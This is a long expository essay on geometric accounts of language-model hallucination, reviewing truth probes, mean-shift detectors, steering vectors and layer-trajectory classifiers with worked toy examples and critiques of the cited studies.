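# Geometric and representation-space accounts of errors in language models

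## Representation space and what it means to call an error a displacement

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. It computes those probabilities through intermediate lists of numbers, and each list can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. As the model processes a sentence, these points move through the space. Geometric accounts of error hold that when a model outputs something false, its internal point is displaced from where it would have been for a correct answer, and that the displacement has a recognisable form: a shift along one line, a path that turns aside, a position outside some region, or interference between overlapping features. Rival explanations, which do not require such a form, hold that the model never stored the answer, or that it did but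 something kept the answer from the output.

Most of the errors in question go by the name hallucination, meaning fluent output that is false or unsupported by the given source.

### From text to the next token

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a starting vector for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe this as repeated addition. In each layer an attention block gathers information from the current token and the earlier ones and adds a vector to a running sum. A feedforward block, which works on one token at a time, then adds another:

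new state = old state + attention update + feedforward update

The running sum is the residual stream. Its value for one token at one layer is a hidden state, and the space of possible hidden states is representation space. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (Marín, 2026) examined seven models whose hidden states each contain between 1,536 and 5,120 numbers. Most current models rescale the hidden state to a standard size before each block processes it, and once more at the end.

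After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by the unembedding, a matrix with one vector for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, or logit, equal to the dot product of the hidden state with that token's vector, plus a constant in some models. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. Only differences between logits matter, because adding the same amount to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. The system then takes the most probable token, or draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

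Because each component adds its output to the residual stream, a token's logit is a sum with one term per component. We can therefore measure how much a single attention head raised one token's logit relative to another's. This measurement is important to the view that errors occur when the contributions to a wrong answer outweigh those to the right one.

### Directions, features and two kinds of vector

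A feature is a property of the input or output that a model represents, such as the sentiment of a review. Many researchers work from the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that models store features as directions in representation space along which a property varies. In the standard example, subtracting the word vector for "Spain" from the one for "Madrid" and adding the one for "France" gives a result close to "Paris". *The World Inside Neural Networks*, an essay by the interpretability company Goodfire, adds that under this hypothesis the distance along the direction gives the intensity of the concept. Complications include superposition and manifolds. In superposition, a model may store more features than the space has dimensions, so their directions overlap. Hidden states may also lie on or near curved surfaces, called manifolds, where a straight move leads off the surface.

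This research often uses three tools. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from hidden states. Steering adds a chosen vector to hidden states while the model runs. Activation patching replaces a hidden state in one run with the matching state from another run, to see what changes.

Some accounts use a sentence encoder instead of the answering model's hidden states. A sentence encoder is a separate model that turns a whole text into one vector, so that similar texts lie close together. Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, uses one because a company that reaches a model through another firm's interface can see the question and the answer but not the model's internal states. The vector describes only the finished text, not how the model produced it. The encoder's training also places texts with similar vocabulary and topics close together,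 whether or not they are true. For the question "What is the capital of Australia?", for example, Marín predicts that the step from the question's vector to the vector for "Sydney" should be statistically indistinguishable from the step to "Canberra". Marín offers this prediction as a working hypothesis, without a general proof.

If the answering model ranks "Sydney" first on one occasion and "Canberra" first on another, its final hidden states must differ, because the unembedding is the same both times. The same mistake can therefore be a displacement in the model's own space but not a detectable one in an encoder's. *Detecting LLM Hallucinations via Embedding Cluster Geometry* (2026) instead uses clusters of token embeddings, the vectors that represent vocabulary items, and one of its failure types is a query that lands where no cluster exists.

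### Canberra and Sydney in two dimensions

Suppose that hidden states have only two coordinates and that "The capital of Australia is" has two candidate next tokens, "Canberra" and "Sydney". Their unembedding vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the first coordinate is the logit for "Canberra" and the second is the logit for "Sydney". This example leaves out the final rescaling.

| Final state | Canberra logit | Sydney logit | Probability of Canberra | Move from (2, 1) | Distance from (0, 0) |
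|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0.73 | none | 2.24 |
| (0.5, 1) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.38 | (−1.5, 0) | 1.12 |
| (2, 2.5) | 2 | 2.5 | 0.38 | (0, 1.5) | 3.20 |

The state (2, 1) gives the right answer, "Canberra". The states (0.5, 1) and (2, 2.5) both give the wrong answer, "Sydney", with the same probability, because "Sydney" leads by half a logit in each. Nobody could tell these two errors apart from the output alone, but the moves from (2, 1) that produce them are at right angles. The move to (0.5, 1) lowers the score for "Canberra" and leaves the score for "Sydney" unchanged, which looks like a failure to retrieve the right answer. The move to (2, 2.5) leaves the score for "Canberra" unchanged and raises the score for "Sydney" above it, which looks like the right answer was retrieved but outscored.

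The two logits are equal along the diagonal, where both coordinates match. States below the diagonal yield "Canberra" and states above it yield "Sydney". Both moves carry the state the same distance across the diagonal. They differ only in how they shift it parallel to the diagonal, which does not change the softmax output.

The same construction works for real vocabularies, which have tens of thousands of tokens or more. Ma and Wolfinger (2026), in *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, prove that the unembedding divides representation space into convex cells, one for each token. They assign each token a centre at half its unembedding vector *w*, and a weight of *b* + |*w*|²/4, where *b* is the token's constant. The squared distance from a hidden state *h* to the centre, minus the weight, equals |*h*|² minus the token's logit. Since |*h*|² is the same for every token,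 the token with the smallest value of this difference has the largest logit. *Decision Potential Surface* (2025) derives the same flat boundaries and convex regions for classifiers in general.

Whenever a model scores a wrong next token above the right one, its final hidden state is on the wrong side of a boundary. This follows from the last matrix multiplication, whether the error came from a fact absent from the training text, a misleading prompt, or a fault in an attention head. To that extent, the claim that errors are displacements is trivially true. Showing that wrong and right answers have final states in different places does not support a geometric account over its rivals, because they all predict this difference.

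Even the trivial version needs a careful definition of error. A system that samples tokens will output "Sydney" about 27 per cent of the time from the state (2, 1), even though that state lies on the correct side. And a reply that opens with "Sydney" can still be true if it continues "is the largest city, but the capital is Canberra".

### What a displacement account must supply

An account of errors as displacements is falsifiable only if it specifies four things: the space, the reference point from which the state has moved, how to measure the move, and whether the displacement causes the error or only accompanies it. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue for much of this list as a requirement on claims about representations in general. They consider such a claim incomplete until it names the mathematical object, where in the network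 researchers read it, the procedure that produces it, and the changes of coordinates that leave the claim intact. The requirement to address causation is additional and arises because the question here is about errors.

Choosing between hidden states and encoder vectors only partly specifies the space in which an error is a displacement. A hidden state belongs to a particular layer, and two layers with the same number of coordinates need not use them in the same way, so a direction found at one layer may mean something else at another. The place within a layer matters too. Attention compares tokens by taking dot products between "query" and "key" vectors. Yao and colleagues point out that multiplying all the queries by an invertible matrix and all the keys by its inverse transpose can change the angles among the keys, but leaves every output of ordinary dot-product attention the same. The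 function the model computes therefore doesn't determine the angles between its keys. This transformation doesn't change the residual stream, so the angles there stay the same.

Calling an error a displacement suggests that the state has moved away from a reference point where it should have been. Researchers can't observe that point directly, so they use different substitutes. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) average the hidden states of factual examples and those of hallucinated examples, then take the vector between the two averages. This vector describes the displacement between the groups but doesn't identify where any one state should have been. In the forced-completion experiments of *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, Marín starts from the state produced by the question alone, then appends either a correct or an incorrect token and measures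 how the state moves in each case. In *Hallucination Basins*, Cherukuri and Varshney (2026) average over 1,000 uninformative contexts, such as "The" or "Hello". Their account reverses the usual meaning of displacement because an error occurs when the state comes too close to the reference point, which is the centre of a basin that the state can't leave in later layers.

Suppose (0, 0) is the uninformative state in the toy example. The wrong state (0.5, 1) is then closer to it than the correct state is, as the basin account would predict, but the equally wrong state (2, 2.5) is farther away. An account of errors as movement toward the centre would therefore explain only the first of these errors.

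In the table, both wrong states lie 1.5 units from the correct one, but that equality depends on the coordinates. If we multiply the first coordinate of every state by four and divide the first coordinate of every unembedding vector by four, the logits and outputs stay the same, but the first wrong state is now 6 units from the correct one, while the second is still 1.5 units away. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) states the general result that a model's outputs determine its final hidden states only up to an invertible linear map, which does not in general preserve ordinary lengths and angles.

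*How to track your tangent space* (2026) replies that the zero point and the ordinary metric are not arbitrary in a language model, because the residual stream works by addition and a common form of rescaling divides each state by its overall size. The two positions conflict less than they appear to. Stretching one coordinate before the rescaling step would change a state's overall size, and with it the output, so coordinates can be stretched freely only in the vector after the last rescaling, not in the residual stream before it. This is a reason to use distances in the residual stream that does not extend to, for example, distances between keys.

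Even under the ordinary metric, a high cosine similarity, the usual measure of how closely two vectors align, between the states behind a right and a wrong answer means little until one knows the cosine similarity between arbitrary states. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) compared the angles between the representations of 128 entities from the database Wikidata and found that a shared dominant direction raised the cosine similarity of even unrelated entities.

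Measuring only the length of displacements can also miss differences in their direction. In Marín's forced completions, correct and incorrect tokens caused displacements of nearly the same average length, with a mean ratio within 5.5 per cent of one across six models. But the cosine between the displacements fell from 1.00 at the start to between 0.65 and 0.80 at middle depth.

Researchers often compare a probe's weights with a displacement by cosine, or add the weights to hidden states as if they were a displacement. Both are lists of numbers with the same number of entries, but Yao and colleagues object that they behave differently under a change of coordinates. In the stretched example, the first displacement grew by a factor of four, while the unembedding vector for "Canberra", which reads a property off the state as a probe does, shrank by the same factor. Treating probe weights as a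 displacement, or the reverse, requires a choice of metric, which a study should state.

Ferrando and colleagues note that an accurate probe shows a correlation between hidden states and labels, but gives no evidence that the model uses the information. In some designs, the error precedes the displacement. A sentence encoder receives the answer after the model has written it, so its vector cannot have produced the mistake. In forced completion, the experimenter supplies the wrong token, and the displacement follows from it. Marín therefore calls the finding observational and leaves open whether the model is rejecting the token or conforming to it. Cherukuri and Varshney make a stronger claim, reporting that pushing factual states toward a basin raises the probability of hallucination.

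Interventions can also be trivial, because a correction near the output can succeed without reversing what went wrong. Adding (1.5, 0) to the state (0.5, 1) exactly undoes the displacement and restores "Canberra". Adding the same vector to (2, 2.5) gives (3.5, 2.5), which also restores "Canberra", although that state had not been displaced along the first axis.

| Account | Space | Reference point | Measure | Claim about cause |
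|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Hidden states at the last token | Average factual state | Vector between group averages | A signal for detection, within paired examples |
| Marín, forced completion | Hidden states at every layer | State for the question alone | Length and angle separately | Left open |
| Cherukuri and Varshney | Hidden states at every layer | Average state of uninformative contexts | Straight-line distance | The basin produces the error |
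| Marín, sentence encoder | Encoder vectors of unit length | Vector of the question | Angle to the average direction of sound answers | A signal for detection |

### Kinds of error

The word "hallucination" covers different failures, which may not share a geometry. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited papers from five major conferences and found that only 35 per cent defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors who answered their survey, 23 thought hallucination and expressed uncertainty should be distinguished, and four said their own work had done so.

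False facts are the simplest case for a displacement account. "Sydney" is wrong, "Canberra" is right, and a boundary runs between them.

Unfaithfulness to a source differs from factual error because the output is judged against the document rather than the world. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, observes that content with no support in the source can still be accurate. If a model is asked to summarize a text that names Sydney as Australia's capital, "Sydney" is the faithful answer and "Canberra" the unfaithful one. The correct answer is now on the other side of the same boundary. A direction that separates true statements from false ones should therefore not be expected to detect both factual errors and unfaithfulness.

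When a sentence is about an invented entity, there may be no correct token of the expected type. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example "The Parisian Tiger was hunted to extinction in 1885". No such animal existed, so changing the year would not repair the sentence, and the model should have reached a state that leads to a correction or a refusal. Benchmark designers treat this as a separate skill. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) uses several tests, including one for refusing questions about nonexistent things and another that marks unsupported passages in answers drawn from supplied documents.

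Errors in reasoning extend over many tokens. If a model makes a mistake in the second line of a calculation and then proceeds correctly, its final state may be where it should be given the text so far, and the displacement lies much earlier. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes such cases geometrically, as the model following a shortcut that was frequent in its training text and that leads through regions of representation space the training data supports only weakly.

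Some evidence suggests that the internal processes behind errors differ, as well as the outputs. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026), which tested two small Gemma 2 models, reports distinct patterns behind hallucinations. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it attributes the errors to weak control over misleading associations rather than a failure to retrieve the fact. Two models from one family are weak evidence for a general classification, but the result is a reason not to pool benchmarks.

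Kim and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error, which helps in judging whether a wrong answer has a correct state to be displaced from. They put each question to a model in up to 30 paraphrases, with varied instructions and sampling settings but no added hints. If any version brings out the right answer, they call the original mistake a semantic illusion, after the people who say that Moses took two of each animal onto the ark although they know it was Noah. If every version fails and the model never expresses doubt, they call it a confabulation. An illusion fits the language of displacement well, since the same model reaches the right answer from a nearby starting point. For a confabulation there may be no such state to return to. The labels settle at about ten paraphrases, but another rewording could still turn a confabulation into an illusion, and never the reverse, so the confabulation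 rate is only an upper limit on how much knowledge the model cannot reach.

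## The view that errors are a shift along one direction

On the simplest displacement account, false content differs from true content by a roughly constant vector:

state for a false statement ≈ state for the matching true statement + δ

The vector δ would be the same whether the statement concerned capital cities, multiplication or medicine. If so, a dot product with δ would detect errors, and subtracting δ might repair them. The account is easy to test by computing δ from one set of statements and trying it on another.

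### The linear representation hypothesis

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguished three senses in which researchers call a concept linear. If the concept is the change from male to female, the subspace sense means that the vector from "king" to "queen" points the same way as the vector from "man" to "woman". In the measurement sense, a linear probe can read the concept off a hidden state. In the intervention sense, adding a vector changes the concept without changing others, such as the language of the text.

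Park and colleagues proved that these senses are connected at the last layer. The differences between the unembedding vectors of such word pairs share a common direction, *g*. If the next word must be either "king" or "queen", the log-odds of "queen" equal a positive multiple of the dot product of *g* with the hidden state, so *g* works as a probe. Steering requires another vector, *s*, whose dot product must be positive with *g* and zero with the direction of every concept that can vary separately. Park and colleagues estimate *s* by multiplying *g* by the inverse covariance matrix of the vocabulary's unembedding vectors.

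They tested this on LLaMA-2-7B with 27 concepts: 22 from a word-analogy test, four pairs of languages, and word frequency. Word pairs lined up with their concept's direction much better than random pairs did for every concept except the relation of a thing to its part. Adding the male-to-female vector to the model's state for "Long live the" made "queen" the most probable next word, and at higher strengths "king" dropped out of the top five.

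None of this shows that truth is represented linearly. The 27 concepts are relations between words, while truth is a property of a whole statement. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that existing proofs cover only the last layer, whereas truth probes often do best in the middle layers. They also distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which every feature is a direction, from a weak version, in which some are. The strong version is false, since some models arrange the days of the week in a circle, but the weak version is hard to refute because finding one feature that isn't a direction doesn't rule out others that are.

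A truth direction requires only the weak version to hold, but the weak version gives little reason to expect one. Each claim of a truth direction therefore needs its own evidence for a given model, layer and dataset. Probe results also depend on how the feature is defined. In a network trained on moves from the board game Othello, linear probes distinguished black pieces from white with only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, but distinguished "my" pieces from "your" pieces with 99 per cent accuracy. Similarly, the label "false" might not match the property that a model encodes, or might match it only on some datasets.

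### How researchers found directions for truth

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for a truth direction without telling the probe any correct answers. They wrote each yes-no question twice, once answered "Yes" and once answered "No", and recorded the hidden state for each version. They then subtracted the average "Yes" state from all the "Yes" states, and the average "No" state from all the "No" states, so that the wording alone would not separate the two groups. Finally, they trained a linear probe to give the versions probabilities of being true, *p*⁺ and *p*⁻, by minimising

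(*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The left-hand term penalises probabilities that do not add up to one, and the right-hand term penalises probabilities near 0.5. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while a probe that always outputs 0.5 has a loss of 0.25.

The method, called Contrast-Consistent Search, averaged 71.2 per cent accuracy across ten datasets and five models. The models' own answers, corrected for a bias toward one label, averaged 67.2 per cent, and a probe trained with correct answers reached 83.7. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by opening the prompt with wrongly answered questions. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, but the probe's accuracy on it rose from 82.1 to 83.8. This suggested that hidden states could contain a right answer that the output did not give. However, prefixes with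 correct answers had a similar effect, so the drop may have come from the unfamiliar format rather than the wrong answers.

The method's weakness is that many features besides truth take opposite values in the two versions of a question. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference, the wording, but that the next most prominent difference may not be knowledge. Lee and colleagues, whose mean-shift study is the fullest statement of the one-direction view, applied the method to hallucinated text in 2026 and obtained an AUROC of only 0.537.

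In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used simple labelled statements, such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". They first used activation patching to find where LLaMA-2 models stored information relevant to whether a statement is true. Replacing "Chicago" with "Toronto" makes the first statement true, so they copied hidden states from the true version into the false one and checked whether the model's output changed from "FALSE" to "TRUE". Some of the states that affected the output were at the end of the statement, including its full stop. They averaged these states separately for true and false statements, then took the difference between the two averages.

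These directions carried over between different subjects. In the models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers classified statements about Spanish vocabulary with more than 95 per cent accuracy. Marks and Tegmark also checked that the probes were not just detecting probable text. After "The city of Paris is not in", the most probable country is France, which makes the statement false. Across their negated statements about cities, truth and probability correlated at −0.63, and probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on datasets of this kind.

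They then added the directions to hidden states, or subtracted them, and scored the effect. A score of 0 means no change, and a score of 1 means the model labels a false statement "TRUE" as confidently as it does true statements, or the reverse. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference of averages computed from city statements and their negations scored 0.85 for turning false to true and 0.97 for turning true to false. The weights of a logistic regression trained on the same data scored only 0.33 and 0.52, although the two probes classified the test statements about equally well. The gap was smaller in the 70-billion-parameter model, where the regression weights scored 0.61 and 1.00 and the difference of averages scored 0.81 and 0.95.

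One result complicates the idea that these interventions act on truth. In the smaller model, the difference between the average representations of likely and unlikely text scored 0.70 and 0.54, even though it classified truth poorly. Marks and Tegmark suggest this happened because nearly all the true statements in that test were also probable. They add that they cannot distinguish "true" from "commonly believed" with such uncontroversial statements.

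*A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) extended the approach from false facts to unfaithful text. Linear probes on the model Gemma-2-9B reached an F1 score of 0.98 on news summaries, but only 0.70 on a synthetic set of contradictions. F1 accounts for both missed errors and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1.

### Why training might produce a truth direction

Language models are trained to predict text, so it is not obvious why they would represent truth at all. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose that they do so because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false statements near other false ones. After a claim that the moon landing was a hoax, a model predicts the next words better if it raises the probability of a claim that the Earth is flat. In a corpus of news articles, they found that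 two events from the same article were both labelled "certainly false" about twice as often as chance would predict. This is weak support, because the label marks an event that did not happen, and an article can truthfully report that an event did not happen.

Ravfogel and colleagues demonstrate the mechanism in a toy model, a one-layer transformer trained on sequences of a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute. The attributes were either both correct or both random. When the model processes a subject and an attribute, the layer adds the attribute it has stored for that subject and subtracts the one in the text. It does something similar for the subject. If the text matches the stored fact, these terms partly cancel and leave a shorter vector. Normalisation then rescales all the vectors to the same length, which turns the difference in length into a difference in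 direction. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that a linear separator between true and false exists in the model's output at the attribute token only when the normalisation step is included.

In larger versions with all parameters trained, the models memorised the facts first and learned to separate true from false later. "True" here means only that the training text pairs the subject with that attribute more often than with any other.

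### The mean-shift study

Lee and colleagues asked how much of the detectable difference between factual and hallucinated text a single vector captures. They ran three base models, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, on three datasets: TruthfulQA, with 4,135 examples; HaluEval-Dialogue, with 20,000; and FaithDial, with 5,848. The models did not write the answers. They read supplied text labelled as factual or hallucinated, and the researchers recorded the hidden state at the last token. The shift is the difference between the two class averages:

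δ = average hallucinated state − average factual state

Projecting states onto δ is usually not the best way to tell the classes apart. Suppose states have two coordinates, and factual states average (0, 0) while hallucinated ones average (1, 1), so δ is (1, 1). Within each class, the coordinates are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. The second coordinate separates the classes far better than the first, but projection onto δ weights both equally and has an AUROC of 0.75.

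Fisher's linear discriminant chooses the weights *w* that make the squared gap between the class averages as large as possible relative to the variance within the classes:

(*w* · δ)² / (*w*ᵀΣ*w*)

Here Σ is the within-class covariance matrix, and the best weights are *w* = Σ⁻¹δ. In the example, this divides each entry of δ by the variance of its coordinate, which gives (0.25, 4) and raises the AUROC to 0.93. When coordinates are correlated, multiplying by Σ⁻¹ also uses one coordinate to cancel noise in another. Marks and Tegmark prove that for normally distributed classes with the same covariance, logistic regression finds the same direction.

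The classes in this example have identical shapes and differ only by δ, so the shift account is exactly true of them, but δ is still not the best detector. The distinction Yao and colleagues draw between a displacement and a probe explains why. The displacement δ describes how states move, and the probe *w* is used to detect whether they have moved. If we change coordinates by an invertible matrix and recompute Σ⁻¹δ, every state keeps its score, whereas scores from projection onto δ can change.

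Σ is hard to estimate because it has between six and eight million distinct entries for states with 3,584 or 4,096 coordinates. Inverting a poor estimate also magnifies its errors. To reduce this problem, shrinkage discriminant analysis pulls the estimate toward a multiple of the identity matrix. Regularised logistic regression avoids estimating Σ and penalises large weights instead. Lee and colleagues compared these methods on held-out examples and obtained the following averages over the nine combinations of model and dataset.

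| Classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Projection onto δ | 0.834 |
| δ and four further directions | 0.891 |
| Shrinkage discriminant analysis | 0.920 |
| Logistic regression, unregularised | 0.928 |
| Logistic regression, regularised | 0.952 |
| Small neural network | 0.952 |
| Classification after removing δ | 0.499 |

Shrinkage discriminant analysis closes about 73 per cent of the gap between 0.834 and 0.952. Lee and colleagues conclude that most of the gap comes from the difficulty of estimating the covariance rather than from a more complicated structure. The neural network's results support this conclusion, since the network can fit a curved boundary but stayed within 0.002 of the regularised regression in all nine cases. Regularised regression also worked across 25 models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, and generally did better on larger ones.

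The drop to 0.499 cannot show how much of the signal lies along δ. Marks and Tegmark cite a theorem that if two classes have the same average, the best linear predictor gives every example the same score. Removing δ makes the averages equal, so a linear classifier has to fall to about 0.5, apart from small errors in estimating δ. In the two-coordinate example, δ alone scored only 0.75, but removing it still leaves exactly 0.5.

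Any two averages have exactly one difference, so the existence of a single vector δ is not a finding, and δ need not describe any single error. In the earlier Canberra example, the two wrong states moved from (2, 1) by (−1.5, 0) and by (0, 1.5). The average move is (−0.75, 0.75), which matches neither. The study's more informative results are that projection onto δ works fairly well and that curved boundaries add nothing. Even so, δ accounts for less than 3 per cent of the variance in hidden states, and a probe restricted to 100 randomly chosen coordinates scored 0.840, slightly better than projection onto δ. The difference between factual and hallucinated text is linear, but it is spread so widely that many other readouts also detect it.

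### Whether the shift is an artefact

Lee and colleagues give five reasons to think that their vector, which separates two sets of texts, reflects hallucination rather than differences in how people wrote the texts.

Answer length does not explain the probes' performance. A detector that used only answer length scored at most 0.610, and correcting for length changed the probes' AUROC by no more than 0.003. Other differences in wording could still explain it. With randomly assigned labels, the probes fell to 0.500, which shows that they had not just fitted noise, but a probe that detected writing style would also fall to chance. The same pattern appeared in Llama, Mistral and Qwen, but all three read the same texts, so a quirk of the texts would affect all three. The collapse after removing δ occurred in all nine cases, as the theorem requires.

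Their last and most important reason comes from an intervention. They scaled δ to unit length and added multiples of it to layer 18 of Qwen2.5-7B as it answered multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA. Accuracy varied by 5.8 percentage points across the multiples they tried. For comparison, they used ten random directions, which gave accuracies between 32.1 and 34.2 per cent. A multiple of +2 gave higher accuracy than all ten, and −2 gave lower. Adding the logistic regression's weights had a weaker and irregular effect, which fits Marks and Tegmark's results and the distinction between displacements and probes.

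But the paper is inconsistent about the sign of δ. It defines δ as pointing from factual to hallucinated, so adding a positive multiple should make the answers worse. Its appendix says that positive multiples move states away from hallucination, and reports that they made the answers better. This result supports the shift account if the experiment used the reversed vector, and otherwise contradicts it. Other researchers had been steering models toward truthful answers since at least 2023, but Lee and colleagues call their own experiment a pilot on one model and one dataset. They say the result still needs a systematic test across models and datasets, and accept that they cannot rule out confounds without testing freely generated text.

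### Where the direction fails to transfer

The same paper contains the strongest evidence against a single direction. The average cosine between the shifts from different datasets was only about 0.12. Random vectors in a space of this size would average about 0.013, so the shifts are only slightly aligned. As a result, the probes transferred poorly. Probes on Mistral-7B that Lee and colleagues adapted to a new dataset using 500 labelled examples averaged 0.703, compared with 0.931 for probes trained and tested on the same dataset. Researchers still disagree about whether a better choice of training data would reveal a more general truth direction.

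Lee and colleagues think that different kinds of hallucination have different directions. As evidence, they split TruthfulQA into halves by question category and found that the shifts from the halves had an average cosine of 0.849. But the halves also share a format and labelling conventions, so an artefact of TruthfulQA would make them agree too. Comparisons between datasets do not clearly favour their explanation either. HaluEval-Dialogue and FaithDial both consist of dialogue, but their shifts are less similar to each other (cosines between 0.075 and 0.098) than either is to the shift from TruthfulQA.

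A pilot with text that the model generated itself is even more damaging to an account of errors. Lee and colleagues collected 817 answers to TruthfulQA questions from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 447 factual and 370 hallucinated. A probe on this model scored 0.943 on supplied answers, but the direction learned from supplied text scored 0.477 on the model's own answers, no better than guessing. The shift computed from the generated answers had a cosine of −0.095 with the shift from supplied ones. The model and the benchmark were the same, and the main difference was who had written the answers. Lee and colleagues therefore restrict their claims to supplied text.

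This one small pilot does not settle whether generated errors have a shift of their own. But the failure is what we would expect from the toy model of Ravfogel and colleagues. In that model, the truth signal arises from a mismatch between the attribute in the text and the attribute the model has stored. A false answer that someone else wrote will often produce this mismatch. If a model has stored "Sydney" as the capital of Australia and then writes "Sydney", there is no mismatch, and its state should look like the state for a true statement.

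## The view that errors are paths that turn aside or get trapped

A model computes a hidden state at every layer for every token, so these states form a path leading to each answer. Several researchers look for errors in this path instead of comparing average states at one place in the network. Some propose that the states for a wrong answer move in a different direction from those for a right one, and others that they enter a region that later computation cannot leave. The path can run across layers, following one token from its starting vector to the unembedding, or across tokens, following the text as the model writes it. In a path across tokens, each step depends on the token sampled at the step before.

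### Rotation across layers

The forced completions in *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* follow the path across layers. Marín wrote 300 questions about finance, medicine and transport. Each gives two displacements at every layer, one for a correct continuation and one for an incorrect one, both measured from the state for the question alone. If both have length *r* and the angle between them is θ, the correct state *h*⁺ and the incorrect state *h*⁻ are separated by

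|*h*⁺ − *h*⁻|² = 2*r*²(1 − cos θ)

The lengths were nearly equal on average, so almost all of the separation comes from the angle. If both states have length *r*, they are 0.63*r* apart at the middle-layer cosine of 0.80 and 0.84*r* apart at 0.65.

To see how the rotation affects the output, Marín used the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to states from earlier layers. He computed the correct token's share of the two continuations' combined probability. In the correct runs, this share ended between 0.72 and 0.93 in the six models with usable results. In the incorrect runs, it fell as low as 0.08 in three of them, making the wrong token 11.5 times as probable as the correct one. The paper's title describes this as rejection, but a model that rejected "Sydney" might be expected to give "Canberra" the higher probability. Marín also leaves open the reading that the models conform to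 the supplied token, which fits the result at least as well.

Any two different continuations will move the states to different places, even if neither is false. Separating the effect of falsehood from that of a different word requires a third continuation that is equally common but unrelated to the question, such as "Tuesday". If the angle between the displacements for "Tuesday" and "Canberra" is as wide as the angle between those for "Sydney" and "Canberra", the rotation only reflects a change of word. Marín calls this random-token control the priority for the next experiment.

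The control might need to use whole sentences. Marín describes the continuations as single tokens, but reports a cosine of 1.00 between the displacements at the embedding layer. A state at that layer is the vector for one token, so two different tokens would give a lower cosine. The reported value suggests that the measured position held the same token in both runs. The sample answers in the appendix are whole sentences, such as "Drive. You need the car at the car wash", and all end in a full stop. If Marín measured the states at the full stop, they reflect two sentences that give different reasons, and the comparison no longer isolates one fact. The attention results have a similar problem. In correct runs, 60 to 65 per cent of attention went to keywords that settle the question, against 42 to 46 per cent in incorrect runs, but some of the sample keywords, such as "bleeding", occur only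 in the correct answer.

Marín also copied the correct run's state into the incorrect run, one layer at a time, and measured how much of the correct token's logit this restored. A score of 0 means none and 1 means all. LLaMA-2 13B averaged about 0 at every depth. Mistral 7B averaged 0.32 on questions that depended on a specialist rule, with a standard deviation of 0.96. No layer restored the answer consistently. Marín suggests the divergence may build up over many layers, though he does not rule out a local cause that the method missed.

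This null result is hard to reconcile with the design. If two runs differ only in their last token, replacing the whole state at that token with the one from the correct run makes the rest of the computation identical to that run, so recovery should be 1 at every layer. If the answers were whole sentences, a patch just before the last layer should still recover most of the logit. Marín excluded a third model, StableLM-2, partly because its recovery was about 1 even at the first layer, which he considered impossible. A working patch would produce that result for single-token answers, but not the average of 1.38 that StableLM-2 reached on one group of questions. Until someone explains these scores, they are weak evidence about whether the divergence has one source or many.

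### Classifiers that read the whole path

In *Truth as a Trajectory*, Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026) measured each displacement from the previous layer's state, so it equals the update that one layer adds. They appended candidate answers to multiple-choice questions, recorded the updates at every layer for every token, and joined them into one sequence. They then trained an LSTM, a small network that processes a sequence one item at a time, to predict whether the answer was right.

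Before using the LSTM, they tried simpler measures of the path on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, including its speed, acceleration, curvature and total length. Speed did best, but no measure consistently matched the accuracy of the models' own answers, so none reliably distinguished paths to wrong answers from paths to right ones.

The LSTM did better, especially on datasets it had not seen. After training on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, it averaged 79.3 per cent accuracy on eight other datasets, against 70.5 for a linear probe on the middle layer. It also beat the probe on average with each of the other seven training sets. But without one dataset, BoolQ, the lead after training on ARC-Challenge shrinks from 8.8 points to 4.2. The LSTM trained on ARC-Challenge scored 96.9 per cent on BoolQ, which is odd because an LSTM trained on BoolQ itself scored only 85.1.

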